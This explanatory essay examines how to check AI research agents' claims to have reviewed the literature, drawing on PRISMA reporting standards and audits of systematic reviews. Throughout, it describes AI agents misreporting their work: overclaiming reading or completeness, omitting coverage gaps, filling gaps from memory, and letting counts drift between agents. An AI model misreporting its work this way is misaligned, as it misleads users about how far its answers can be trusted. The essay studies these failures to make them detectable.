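# Verifying an AI's claims to have surveyed the evidence

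## What an AI asserts when it says it has reviewed the evidence

AI systems built on language models can search the web, open documents and write a cited report on request. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, lists literature reviews among the jobs that suit the product best. These systems often tell the user that they reviewed the literature, read the documents or found everything relevant. These are survey claims, a term that covers any statement an AI makes about the search, selection or reading behind its answer.

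When an AI says it has surveyed the evidence, the user has little to judge the claim by. The user sees only the finished answer, and a fluent summary looks much the same whether the AI read forty papers or none. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, asks what such systems can do without human judgment, and "how would a reviewer know?" The same question applies when an AI only looks things up. Answering it starts with working out what the system has asserted.

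### Five assertions in one claim

In an invented example, a user asks an AI whether night-shift work raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, and it replies, "I reviewed the published literature in PubMed and Google Scholar. The relevant cohort studies point to a modest increase in risk." (PubMed is a database of biomedical papers, and cohort studies follow groups of people over time.) The reply contains one finding about diabetes and five assertions about the work the AI did, any of which could be false while the others are true.

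| Assertion | True if | Evidence that could show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The system sent queries to PubMed and to Google Scholar | A log of the run with no query to one of them |
| Selection | Some rule decided which of the studies found were relevant, and the system kept to it | Discarded studies that fit the rule, or kept ones that do not |
| Reading | The text of the studies reached the model, to the depth that "reviewed" implies | A log in which a study appears only as an entry in a list of search results |
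| Use | The answer follows from what the studies report | A cited study that reports something else, or a contrary finding that the answer leaves out |
| Completeness | The search missed little that would change the answer | A large cohort study that the search did not find |

A good log is enough to verify the search assertion and most of the reading assertion. Checking selection, which researchers call screening, also requires a stated rule, because without one nobody can tell a wrong exclusion from a right one. To check use, someone has to compare the answer with the sources. Completeness is hard to verify because it concerns sources that the system never saw, so no log of the run can establish it. It is measured by recall, the share of all relevant sources that a search found, and nobody knows the total unless they have found the sources some other way. One missed study is enough to refute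 "I found everything".

Statements of absence deserve particular care because a reader who sees only "I found no trials" in the finished answer cannot tell whether the search worked and matched nothing or never ran properly. The search software does distinguish the two cases. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function of the company's Claude models, a search without matches returns an empty list, while a failed search returns an error code.

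Part of the problem is that "reviewed" is vague, and readers assume it describes thorough work. Researchers have given the word a stricter meaning. A systematic review finds, selects and appraises studies by stated methods, so that others can check or repeat it, and its authors report those methods under the PRISMA 2020 guideline. An AI can say it has reviewed the evidence without following or reporting any such methods.

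A survey claim can fail without being false. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied a related problem, how AI programming tools report their own work. They distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond what the records establish, and point out that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. Where the records cannot establish what happened, they leave the case unresolved. The same distinctions apply to the diabetes example. If the log holds no query to PubMed, it contradicts the claim. If it holds one query and three abstracts, "the published literature" overstates what the AI reviewed. If nobody kept a log, the claim cannot be settled either way.

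### What "the literature" can refer to

When a model describes the literature, it may be drawing on its training data, on search result snippets, or on documents it has opened. The answer can be worded identically in all three cases.

A model can answer from what it learned in training without searching. Developers often intend this. OpenAI tells developers that its models can choose whether to search, depending on the prompt, and Anthropic describes Claude as answering directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or the fundamentals of a science. This is sensible for many questions, where a search would add cost and delay without improving the answer. But an answer from training gives the user no list of papers to inspect, and it cannot include anything published after the model's training data ends. A model that answers the diabetes question from memory may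 well describe the field correctly, but it has not reviewed the evidence in the sense the user is likely to understand.

An AI may also have seen only search extracts, or snippets, from its sources. A snippet may contain the sentence that answers the question but omit the sample size, the comparison group or a caveat two lines later. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of models with search tools, therefore sorts answers by reading depth, or how much of a source reached the model. Its classes are answers from snippets alone, answers where the model opened a page but did not cite it, and answers where the model cited a page it had opened.

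An AI that has opened a document may still have read only part of it. In the main setting of *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well agents find papers that could inspire new research, the agents see only titles and abstracts. An abstract gives the main result but often leaves out other important details. A variant lets agents request full papers, but each request returns at most 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of the median paper. After one request for a paper of that length, an agent could say it had opened the full paper even though it had received less than half of the text.

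Rough arithmetic shows why depth matters for large reviews. Google estimates that a typical task for its standard research agent takes about 80 search queries and 250,000 tokens of input, a token being a word or piece of a word. The *ScholarCatalyst* figures imply a median paper of about 29,000 characters, or some 7,300 tokens at four characters each. The input would hold about 34 such papers if it contained nothing else. The real number must be lower, because search results also take up room and Google expects 50% to 70% of the input to be cached, which normally means text sent again from an earlier step. An agent on that budget that reports having reviewed a hundred papers cannot have read them all in full, though it might still have found the right ones.

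An AI can also fetch a page without reading all of it. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) describes a feature in which Claude writes code to filter search results and web pages before they enter its context, the text a model has available as it writes. The filtering is meant to discard irrelevant material and probably helps with many tasks, but a page can appear in the log as fetched when the model received only a few paragraphs of it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, counting content as read when it enters the agent's context through a tool. Coverage can then be defined as the share of the material in question whose text reached the model. Neither measure shows how well the model used the text it received.

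### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model that runs its own searches, opens sources and writes a cited report. Companies often sell these agents under the name "deep research". Their designs differ in detail but follow broadly the same sequence of steps.

OpenAI's *Deep research* explains that in ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions before the agent starts, and an intermediate model then rewrites the request as a longer prompt. The agent therefore researches a somewhat different question from the one the user wrote. Google offers an optional step in which the user can inspect and change the agent's plan.

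The agent then plans its search by breaking the question into smaller ones. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, distinguishes parallel, sequential and tree-based planning. For the diabetes question, an agent with a parallel plan might run separate queries on nurses, factory workers and rotating shifts at the same time. With a sequential plan, it would use the results of one query to shape the next. With a tree-based plan, it would branch into several lines of inquiry and extend some of them.

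Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the middle of the process to a choice among three actions: search, fetch or stop. A search returns a ranked list, and each entry has a title, a web address and a snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page, unless the page no longer exists or its site blocks automated visitors. After each action the agent chooses again, with the history so far in view. When it stops, it has a pool of evidence, and it writes the report from that pool. In their notation:

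$$r = f_\theta(q, D)$$

Here *r* is the report, *q* the question, *D* the pool of evidence and θ the model's learned parameters. The report therefore depends on both the evidence and what the model learned in training. When the evidence runs short, the model can fill the gap from memory, a failure that Yu and colleagues call synthesis hallucination. A reader cannot tell from the report which parts came from memory.

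Agents also need to keep notes on long tasks. The basic agent in *DRBench* (2025), a test of research agents for businesses, saves its findings in a vector store, a database that retrieves passages by similarity of meaning. The part of the system that writes the report queries this store, so a passage the query misses may play no part in the report, even though the agent read it earlier.

Many systems divide the work among several models. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a lead agent saves a plan and creates subagents, each subagent searches and returns its findings, the lead agent combines them, and a review agent attaches the sources. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its own version, in which subagents work in parallel before "condensing the most important tokens for the lead research agent".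 In such a system, the model that writes "I read the studies" may have seen only summaries of them. Whether the sentence is true depends on whether "I" includes the subagents. Smyth and colleagues use a generous standard, counting a file as read if either the main agent or a subagent read it. That seems fair to the system as a whole, but a summary may have left out something important.

The agent stops searching when it judges that it has enough evidence or when it reaches a limit. Developers can cap the number of tool calls in OpenAI's research models, and Google's agent can run for at most 60 minutes. Yu and colleagues list premature stopping, or answering before collecting the necessary evidence, among the common errors. The final answer can sound equally confident whether the agent ran out of budget or stopped because new searches turned up nothing new.

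### The run record and the final report

A language model produces text. It cannot contact a search engine or open a file without other software, called the harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says of the company's system, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the conversation for the model to use.

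The harness can log each of these exchanges, including what the model requested, whether the request succeeded and what text came back. This log is the run record. The final report is what the user receives at the end, including anything the model writes about how it reached the answer. OpenAI's output format separates the two by listing each search, each opened page and each search within a page as its own item, and putting the final answer in a separate message.

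In the run record, the harness logs each query that ran and the results it returned. The model writes the queries, and can choose bad ones, but it doesn't write the log entries. It does write every word of the final report, and it produces the sentences about its own work by the same process as its sentences about diabetes. Nothing in that process forces "I searched PubMed" to match a PubMed query in the log. In a simple agent, the true history is often in the context, so the model can give an accurate account. In a system with subagents, some of that history may never have reached the model that writes the report.

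Google's agent can show summaries of its intermediate reasoning, a setting that is off by default. These may help a user follow the work, but they are still the agent's own account of it, not an independent record. A list of retrieved web addresses is better evidence. OpenAI gives developers a list of all the addresses its search tool retrieved, which is often longer than the list of citations. It also describes these as the addresses the model "consulted", but retrieving an address does not establish that the model opened the page. To check a claim that the model read a page, a checker needs to know what text the harness returned to the model.

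### Overclaims and factual errors

An overclaim is a report of work that the run record shows the system did not do. Smyth and colleagues, who built a test to measure how often agents overclaim, stress that the definition requires no inference about whether the model meant to deceive anyone. A report can be an overclaim even if the delivered work is correct. They distinguish overclaims, which a checker compares with the agent's own tool records, from hallucinations, which a checker compares with the input or with knowledge of the world.

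A model can answer correctly and still misdescribe the work it did, or describe its work accurately and answer wrongly. Suppose that night-shift work does raise the risk of diabetes. A model that ran no searches and wrote the reply quoted earlier would be right about the risk, but its account of the work would be false. Another model might write: "I ran two searches and read three abstracts, and they suggest no increase in risk." If its log matched that description, its account would be honest even though its answer was wrong. Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction for programming work, where an agent can accurately report an unfinished task or misreport a successful one.

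A survey claim matters even when the answer is correct, because people who consult a research agent don't yet know whether it is. The claim helps them decide how much checking is left to do. Someone who believes that a system has gone through the cohort studies has less reason to look for them. The second model's user at least knows that three abstracts are thin support, and can keep looking.

The completeness assertion doesn't fit the definition of an overclaim well. If a system ran every search it reports but missed the largest cohort study, "I found all the relevant studies" is false, yet nothing in the run record contradicts it. The error concerns the state of the field, and finding it takes evidence from outside the run. A report may also cite forty papers, skip half of the documents the user supplied and include no statement about coverage. Smyth and colleagues call this an omission,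 separate from an explicit overclaim and from an admission that the review was partial, and they count omissions and overclaims together as misleading. A check that looks only for false sentences would miss the omission.

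## What systematic-review standards require an author to disclose

Medical journals published unsupported claims to have surveyed the evidence long before AI systems began to make them. For most of the twentieth century, doctors could publish a review of the evidence on a treatment without explaining how they had searched or which studies they had left out. Huth, in *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews* (2008), recalls that when he edited the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, editors regarded review authors as experts and saw no need to question their methods. The journal also once rejected a review of blood flow in the brain because an eminent adviser had never heard of its author. A more prestigious journal then published it, and many researchers cited it.

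*The medical review article* (1987), by the physician Cynthia Mulrow, assessed 50 reviews from four major medical journals. Forty had a clear purpose and 37 a clear conclusion, but only one clearly explained how its authors had found, selected and validated their information. Progress was slow. *The medical review article revisited* (1999), by McAlister, Clark and colleagues, found that fewer than a quarter of 158 reviews from 1996 described how the evidence had been identified, evaluated or combined.

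Some of these reviews harmed patients. In the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers describe a 1992 study that compared 30 years of expert advice on heart attacks with what the trials available at each point could have shown. After trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, 13 years passed before more than half of the experts recommended them, even for specific cases. The study did not test whether disclosing methods would have improved the advice, but it showed that expertise was a poor guarantee that an author had taken account of the evidence. A reader who saw only the finished review had little chance of noticing when the author had not, and an AI's user is in much the same position.

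### What authors report under PRISMA 2020

PRISMA 2020 is a 27-item checklist, with a flow diagram, for reporting systematic reviews. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie et al., 2021) sets out the items, and *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher et al., 2021) gives the reasons for them. The checklist was designed mainly for reviews of health treatments, though many of its items suit other subjects. The first item is to put "systematic review" in the title. The explanation paper advises against "literature review" because the term doesn't tell readers whether the authors worked systematically. An AI's statement that it "reviewed the literature" doesn't tell readers whether it worked systematically either.

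Item 5 requires authors to "specify the inclusion and exclusion criteria for the review". For the question about night shifts and diabetes, they might include cohort studies that compared night workers with day workers and counted new cases of type 2 diabetes. A reader can then apply the criteria to any study, included or not. The wording has to be precise. The explanation paper warns against excluding studies for having "no relevant outcome data", because this could mean either that the researchers never measured diabetes or that they measured it and did not report the result. The second possibility should worry a reader because researchers sometimes leave out disappointing results.

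Authors also list every database, register, website and other source they searched, and the date they last searched each one (item 6). If a reader knows of a large cohort study that the review omits, these details help explain why. The study may have come out after the search, or the authors may never have searched the database that holds it. If neither is true, the search or the screening probably went wrong.

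Item 7 requires authors to present the full search strategy for every database, register and website. The 2009 version of PRISMA required this for only one database. With the full strategy, a librarian could notice that the authors searched for "night shift" but forgot "rotating shift". Anyone can also test whether the strategy retrieves studies already known to be relevant. The explanation paper gives the example of a review of treatments for overactive bladder, in which the team's strategy found all eight studies they tested it on. But the team had taken search terms from five of them, so only the other three were a fair test.

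Selection is harder to check from outside because it involves hundreds of small judgments. Under item 8, authors report how many people screened each record, whether they worked independently and what part any software played. If a program excluded records on its own, they have to say so. The explanation paper notes that using a single screener saves time but is more likely to miss relevant studies. Anyone with the records and the criteria can rescreen a sample and see how often their decisions match the original ones.

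Item 16b may be the most useful item for a sceptical reader. It requires authors to list the studies that look eligible at first sight but that they left out, and to give their reasons. Without this list, a reader can't tell whether the authors rejected a missing study or never found it. The list also lets an expert go straight to the doubtful cases and dispute them.

Authors then report how they judged the risk of bias in each study, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or conduct distorted its result. They name the tool they used (item 11) and present the judgments study by study (item 18), preferably with supporting quotations, so that readers can check each judgment against the study itself. The explanation paper calls a summary such as "two of eight studies successfully blinded participants" inadequate because readers can't tell which two.

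A review team can complete the PRISMA 2020 checklist by reporting a poor search in full detail. Page, McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody should use PRISMA 2020 to assess how well a review was conducted. Each item is also still the team's own claim about what it did, but these claims are much more specific than "we reviewed the literature". "We ran this query in this database on 3 March and retrieved 412 records" could be wrong in several ways, and an outsider could discover most of them.

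### What PRISMA-S adds about the search

*PRISMA-S*, a 16-item extension of PRISMA, contains most of the detail about reporting searches. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) developed it because authors often reported their searches too poorly for anyone to repeat them. Six of the items are directly relevant to checking a search.

| What authors report | What a stranger can test |
|---|---|
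| The database, and the platform used to search it | Whether the same search, run in the same place, gives similar results |
| The exact query | Whether it contains errors or lacks obvious terms |
| Any limits, such as language or year, and the reason for them | Whether a limit removed relevant studies |
| The date of the last search | Which studies the search could have found, and what has appeared since |
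| The number of records from each source | Whether a repeat search returns about the same number |
| The method for removing duplicates | Whether it also removed studies that were not duplicates |

The platform matters because several companies and institutions offer access to the same database. MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers, is available through at least ten platforms, which handle queries differently and can return different results. Authors should also include their queries "copied and pasted exactly as run", because a paraphrase such as "we searched for terms related to shift work and diabetes" omits the details that determine the results.

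The number of records from each source can be used to test the whole search. Someone who repeats the search, limited to the original dates, should get nearly the same number. A drastically different number is a reason for caution because, as Rethlefsen and colleagues point out, it can mean that the published query contains an error or that the database has changed a great deal.

PRISMA-S also covers web searches, which makes it especially relevant to AI. Authors should say which search engine they used, whether they took steps to avoid personalised results, such as searching in a private browser window, and how many results they looked at. One model example is a 2016 Google search in which the reviewers screened the titles of the first 50 results, or five pages. Authors should also declare methods that nobody could fully repeat, such as looking through their own files.

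### The arithmetic of a flow diagram

The PRISMA flow diagram shows how many items entered a review and what happened to them at each stage. The figures below, for a review of night-shift work and diabetes, are invented.

| Stage | Number | Check |
|---|---:|---|
| Records found | 1,240 | Equals the total of the counts from each source |
| Duplicates removed | 310 | |
| Records screened by title and abstract | 930 | 1,240 − 310 |
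| Records excluded | 850 | |
| Reports sought in full | 80 | 930 − 850 |
| Reports not obtained | 6 | |
| Reports assessed in full | 74 | 80 − 6 |
| Reports excluded, with reasons | 52 | Equals the total of the counts for each reason |
| Reports included | 22 | 74 − 52 |

Every record found must end up in exactly one place, as a duplicate, an exclusion, a document the team could not get, or an inclusion. So the final categories have to add up to the starting number:

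$$310 + 850 + 6 + 52 + 22 = 1{,}240$$

Suppose the diagram listed 25 included reports and the other figures stayed the same. Three reports would then be unaccounted for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the team finding three more papers in the reference lists of the others, but the diagram should then show that source. Readers can check the reasons for exclusion in a similar way. If 21 reports had no comparison with day workers, 18 did not measure diabetes and 13 were not cohort studies, the total is 52, as it should be.

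Readers can also use the diagram to catch inaccurate claims. A team that never obtained six potentially relevant papers can't say it read all of them. Similarly, 22 reports may describe fewer than 22 studies. PRISMA distinguishes a record (a title or abstract in a database) from a report (a document about a study) and from the study itself, because one study can produce several papers, and counting each as a separate study would overstate the amount of evidence.

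Checking the arithmetic is a good way to catch carelessness, but consistent numbers are weak evidence that the work took place, since a person or a language model can invent nine numbers that add up. The check is much stronger when the authors share the lists behind the numbers, because a reader can then count the 52 excluded reports and look some of them up. Even then, it can't reveal studies the search missed, since they never enter the diagram.

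AI systems do make errors of this kind. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) built a system of 15 specialised AI agents that carries out a review under PRISMA's guidance, with people making decisions at three points. They audited two complete runs and found counts that drifted as work passed between agents, incomplete retrieval, and unrecorded decisions. By their own assessment, the system fully supports 8 of PRISMA's 27 items and partly supports 11. Two runs can't show how common the errors are. But adding up the numbers takes almost no effort, and PARIS requires its agents to recalculate counts from the logs of individual decisions instead of passing totals along.

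### How well the items fit a research agent

Several items apply easily to research agents, and some are easier for software than for people. The run record can preserve each query word for word, whereas a human reviewer has to remember to copy it. Pages that failed to open correspond to reports that a human team could not obtain. An agent can also state its eligibility criteria, which a reader can apply as they would in a human review.

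Web search fits less well. A traditional database query defines the set of records that match it, but a web search engine ranks pages and gives the agent the top few. "Records found" could then mean either the pages the engine considered or only those it returned. Counting the results that reached the agent is the sensible choice, and it is close to what human reviewers do under PRISMA-S when they stop after a stated number of results.

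A more serious difficulty is that search results change. *Web searching for systematic reviews*, a 2015 case study of reports from a British health research programme, states that bibliographic databases typically return the same results on different dates and to different users, but web search engines may not. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports sending 100 queries to Google twice. The results differed noticeably even when the two searches were almost simultaneous, and they differed more after a week. So if someone repeats an agent's query and gets different pages, that doesn't show that the agent's log is false.

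Saving the results solves part of this problem. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which presents a test for search agents, recommends keeping the search engine's raw responses so that others can replay a run with the same results. A checker can then see what the agent received and whether it used that material well.

Some search engines add to the difficulty by adjusting results to the person searching. Ćurković and Košec (2018), in *Bubble effect*, argue that this personalisation biases the selection of studies in systematic reviews and makes searches impossible to reproduce. Responding to the same criticism of their own review, Piasecki, Waligora and Dranseika (2017), in *Google Search as an Additional Source in Systematic Reviews*, conceded that a Google search is probably not replicable, but said they had relied mainly on PubMed and used Google only as a supplement. That approach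 seems reasonable for agents too, at least on questions where a good database exists. An agent's personalisation depends on what the harness sends to the search engine with the query, such as the user's location, so a full disclosure would have to include that information.

Human reviewers have also often been vague about web searches. Of 308 reviews that used Google or Google Scholar for keyword searches, about 64% gave only minimal details about them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025).

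Agents also choose their queries as they go. A human team usually develops a search strategy, runs it and reports it, so another team can repeat it. An agent given the same question twice may search for different things. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a company's document search system, argues that a single run does not represent such a system, because it chooses what to search for and how many queries to send.

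The differences can be very large. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), researchers gave one commercial research agent an identical prompt ten times and compared the web addresses that its reports cited. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources that two reports share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

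The median overlap in sources was just over 0.01, or about one shared source between two reports that cite 50 each. The reports overlapped more in the organisations and other entities they mentioned, with a median of about 0.12. The source overlap may not be typical, because it comes from a single product and a page can have copies at several addresses. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each report surveyed the same literature.

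A log of queries can therefore show that one run happened as described, but it doesn't give others a method for reaching the same sources. There is some evidence that the search step causes most of the variation. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on Reddit, found that when two runs of a query about large communities retrieved identical sources, the text of their answers was nearly identical in 89.6% of cases. If other systems behave similarly, the lists of retrieved pages are the first place to look for why two answers differ.

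Many systematic reviewers write a protocol before they begin, stating the question, the criteria and the planned search. A reader can compare it with the final report to see whether the reviewers changed their criteria after seeing the results. Item 24 of PRISMA 2020 requires authors to say where readers can find the protocol, or "state that a protocol was not prepared", and to explain any changes to it. An AI agent that settles on its criteria halfway through a survey can later describe them as if it had used them from the start. A harness could prevent this by saving the agent's plan before the first search and logging later changes. Changing the plan is often sensible, since early results can show that the question was badly framed, but the reader should be able to see the changes.

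The screening items are written on the assumption that somebody decides on each record. When an agent opens three of ten search results, it in effect rejects the other seven, and it may never produce a reason. A log can show which pages the agent left unopened but not why, and an explanation the model writes later is not a record of the decision. To satisfy item 16b, the agent would have to write down its reasons as it screened.

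An agent also usually screens alone. A developer could run a second copy of the model and compare the decisions, which would seem to fit PRISMA's definition of independent reviewers as people unaware of each other's decisions. I doubt this would protect as well as a second person would, because two copies of a model are likely to share blind spots. A different model, or a person who checks a sample of the exclusions, would probably catch more mistakes.

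### Scaling disclosure to the claim

One objection is that most questions don't need a systematic review. Cruz and colleagues cite an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication across 195 completed reviews, and estimated staff costs of about $141,000 for a single review. Someone who wants to know whether to worry about a new night job isn't asking for that. Attaching a 27-item checklist to every answer would bury the information the user needs, and most people would stop reading it.

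Most questions don't need a full systematic review, and an AI that does a smaller search can disclose less, as long as it also claims less. If it says, "I ran two searches and read three abstracts," the two queries and links to the abstracts are enough to check that. If it says that it reviewed the published literature, it should also disclose where and when it searched, how it chose among the results and how much of each source it read. If it claims to have found every relevant study, it should disclose nearly everything in PRISMA-S and provide some independent test of what the search missed.

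Review standards already have some of this flexibility. PRISMA-S covers rapid reviews and scoping reviews, which map a field more broadly, and calls for reporting only the items relevant to the methods used. Reviewers can also put long search strategies in a supplementary file to keep the main text readable. An AI could similarly link to its log, which would take little extra work because the harness handles the information anyway.

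Disclosure shouldn't be entirely optional, though. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a flexible format for reporting the results of AI tests, in which a partly completed record is still useful. When the format was applied to existing public results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. This suggests that developers leave out a lot when nobody requires them to report it, but it doesn't show that flexible standards fail, because those results weren't written for the new format. Tying the required disclosure to what an AI claims sets a minimum without burdening simple answers. An AI that can't show its searches can still answer the question about diabetes, but it shouldn't say that it reviewed the literature.

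## Audits of published reviews and the new reporting rules for AI

Systematic-review standards would make a survey claim checkable if authors followed them. Researchers have tested whether authors do by checking published reviews for the required details or by rerunning the published searches. The results show how well these rules have worked for people, which matters to anyone who wants research agents to report under similar ones.

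### Rerunning the searches of 100 reviews

In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024) were the first to try to repeat every database search in a sample of reviews. They randomly selected 100 reviews that were indexed in MEDLINE in November 2021. The reviews came from 78 journals and described 453 database searches, with a median of four per review.

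A search had to meet three conditions to pass. First, the authors had to report six items from PRISMA-S: the database and its platform, whether they searched several databases at once, the full search strategy, any limits, the exact date, and the number of records found. Second, the search had to run as published, without any editing. Third, the rerun had to return nearly the same number of results, once the team had left out records that entered the database after the original search. If *n*₀ is the published count and *n*₁ the new one, the test was:

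$$\frac{|n_1 - n_0|}{n_0} \le 0.10$$

The 10% margin allowed for ordinary changes in the databases and for vaguely reported dates. A review passed only if all its searches did.

One of the 100 reviews passed. Only 22 of the 453 searches were reported with all six items, and 16 met all three conditions. Changing the margin would have made little difference, since two reviews would have passed at 50% and none at 5%. The table shows what happened when the team tried to rerun the searches, including those reported without all six items.

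| Result of the attempt | Searches |
|---|---:|
| Too little detail to attempt | 146 |
| Outside the team's reach, for example because nobody had access to the database | 16 |
| Did not run | 17 |
| Ran only after an expert filled gaps or fixed errors | 142 |
| Ran, but the authors gave no count to compare | 44 |
| Ran, and the count differed by more than 10% | 41 |
| Ran, and the count was within 10% | 47 |
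| Total | 453 |

Twenty-three of these reviews gave no search strategy, and only nine named the database and platform for every search. Most would still have looked transparent to a casual reader, because 99 included a PRISMA flow diagram.

Six of the reruns differed from the published count by more than 1,000%, which means they returned over eleven times as many records as originally reported. A missing bracket or an unreported limit could explain a gap that large, but database growth is unlikely to, especially since the team had excluded newer records. A reader of the published article would have had no reason to doubt that the query produced the published count.

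Six of the 22 fully reported searches also failed the test. They may have failed because different versions of a database return different results and the team couldn't always use the same version, so the failures don't show that anything was misreported. Still, a reader can't treat a completed checklist as proof. Ten of the 16 searches that met every condition contained errors, such as typing mistakes. Everyone who repeats a query with an important term misspelt will miss the same studies.

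Rethlefsen and colleagues compared only the number of records, so a search could pass their test while returning different records. They also didn't assess how good the searches were, or whether the problems would have changed any review's conclusions. PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S were less than a year old when most of these reviews came out, so many of the authors had probably never worked with them. The result is therefore best read as a baseline for the new rules. It is still a poor result, because the 2009 version of PRISMA already required a full search strategy for at least one database.

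### Saying that a review followed a checklist

An earlier audit found a higher but still low figure. Koffel and Rethlefsen (2016) examined 272 systematic reviews from leading journals in paediatrics, cardiology and surgery, and found that 13% gave a reproducible search strategy for every database. The difference doesn't show that reporting got worse over the next few years, because the earlier audit judged reproducibility only by reading the reviews, used different criteria and covered only high-impact journals. The comparison does suggest that audits based on reading alone overestimate how many searches can be repeated.

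*Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews* (Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues, 2022) examined 300 reviews from late 2020 and found no evidence that those citing a reporting guideline were reported more completely than the others. About 71% gave a full search strategy for at least one database, and 38% cited a registration record. More authors said they used a guideline than in a comparison group from 2014, but reporting had improved on only a few items.

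A newer sample shows the same gap between claim and practice. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 reviews whose authors had declared some use of AI. In 154 of them, the authors said they had followed a reporting checklist, but only 93 adequately supported the statement. Of the other 61, 26 cited an outdated version, 9 used the wrong checklist and 26 gave too little documentation. Some of these faults are minor, since an author can cite an old version and still report everything. Even so, a statement that a review followed PRISMA was weak evidence of what its authors had done, much like a claim to have reviewed the literature.

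Requirements may work better than recommendations. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, 18% of reviews shared data, code or similar materials in journals that required authors to share data or state whether it was available, compared with 2% in other journals. The journals differed in other ways too, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap, and 18% is still low. But endorsing a checklist takes an author no effort, whereas an editor can refuse to publish a review that lacks the required statement.

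Editors have limited time to enforce reporting rules, so software that checks compliance is attractive. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, apply language models to this job, and Page, in *Evaluation of automated assessments of systematic review adherence to the PRISMA 2020*, sets out a protocol for testing such tools. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, cite an encouraging result from a related task, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model helped to judge the methodological quality of reviews with a 27-item tool. Its mean accuracy was 96.5%, and its mean kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so accuracy on well-defined items may not remain the main obstacle.

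People also disagree about the right answers, which is harder to resolve. When Bastounis and colleagues checked one another's work, one of their most frequent disagreements was over whether a review had adequately supported its use of PRISMA. A model's measured accuracy on such an item depends partly on whose judgment the test treats as correct. Even a perfect compliance checker would establish only that a review contains a search strategy and a count. It would have passed all six searches whose counts were off by more than a factor of eleven if every item had been filled in, because finding the discrepancy requires running the search.

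### What software could fix

A fair objection is that these audits mostly measure how well people handle tedious paperwork. A review team may run dozens of searches over several months and write them up long afterwards, whereas a research agent's harness can log each search as it runs.

In the sample of 100 reviews, 290 of the 453 searches (64%) ran into trouble at least partly because nobody had published a detail that software could have recorded. Of these, 146 lacked enough detail to attempt, 44 had no count to compare, and 100 needed an expert to choose the platform, among other repairs. Authors were particularly bad at reporting limits and exact dates, which a harness can easily log but which they gave in full for fewer than a quarter of searches.

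A log would also prevent many copying errors. It wouldn't fix a badly written query, but it would let someone else find the mistake.

Readers also need access to the log. None of the 100 reviews had its search strategies in a public repository, although depositing a text file takes a few minutes. Companies that sell research agents may have further reasons to keep logs private, such as protecting their methods or respecting the terms of the sites they search. Software can also give an inaccurate account of its work. In the multi-agent review system that Cruz and colleagues audited, counts drifted as agents passed work along. Automatic logging helps only if a system builds its report from the logs.

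### Rules for authors who use AI

Many authors began using AI for parts of their reviews while they were struggling to report their own searches. Several groups have since written rules for disclosing this use. These groups all assume that a person remains in charge.

The broadest of these efforts is RAISE. In an April 2026 presentation, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair describe how a small group from evidence-synthesis organisations surveyed the field, posted a first version in September 2024 and revised it after comments. More than 30 authors joined the work. According to Cochrane, which is known for its reviews of health treatments, an updated set of three papers followed in June 2025. The first makes recommendations for each role, from review authors to software developers. The second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers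 choosing and using them.

Thomas and Hair distinguish validating a tool from verifying its output. If an AI screens thousands of abstracts, the review team should test beforehand whether it performs well enough on their topic. If it drafts a paragraph or translates a query from one database's format to another's, a person can check the result directly. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how good a tool has to be. A review meant to guide treatment presumably needs a lower rate of missed studies than a quick overview.

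In October 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, adopted a common position based on RAISE. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors "ultimately responsible" for their reviews, including any use of AI. Authors have to declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as whether a study is eligible or how strong the evidence is, but they generally needn't declare a spelling check. A declaration gives the tool's name and version, the dates of use, its purpose, the evidence that it is sound, and its limitations.

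In the statement, Flemyng and colleagues suggest that an AI acting as a second reviewer could reduce the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, which they put at an estimated 13% when a single person screens abstracts. They also call on developers to publish their evaluations. A review team can't easily judge a commercial tool without test results or information about what the tests covered.

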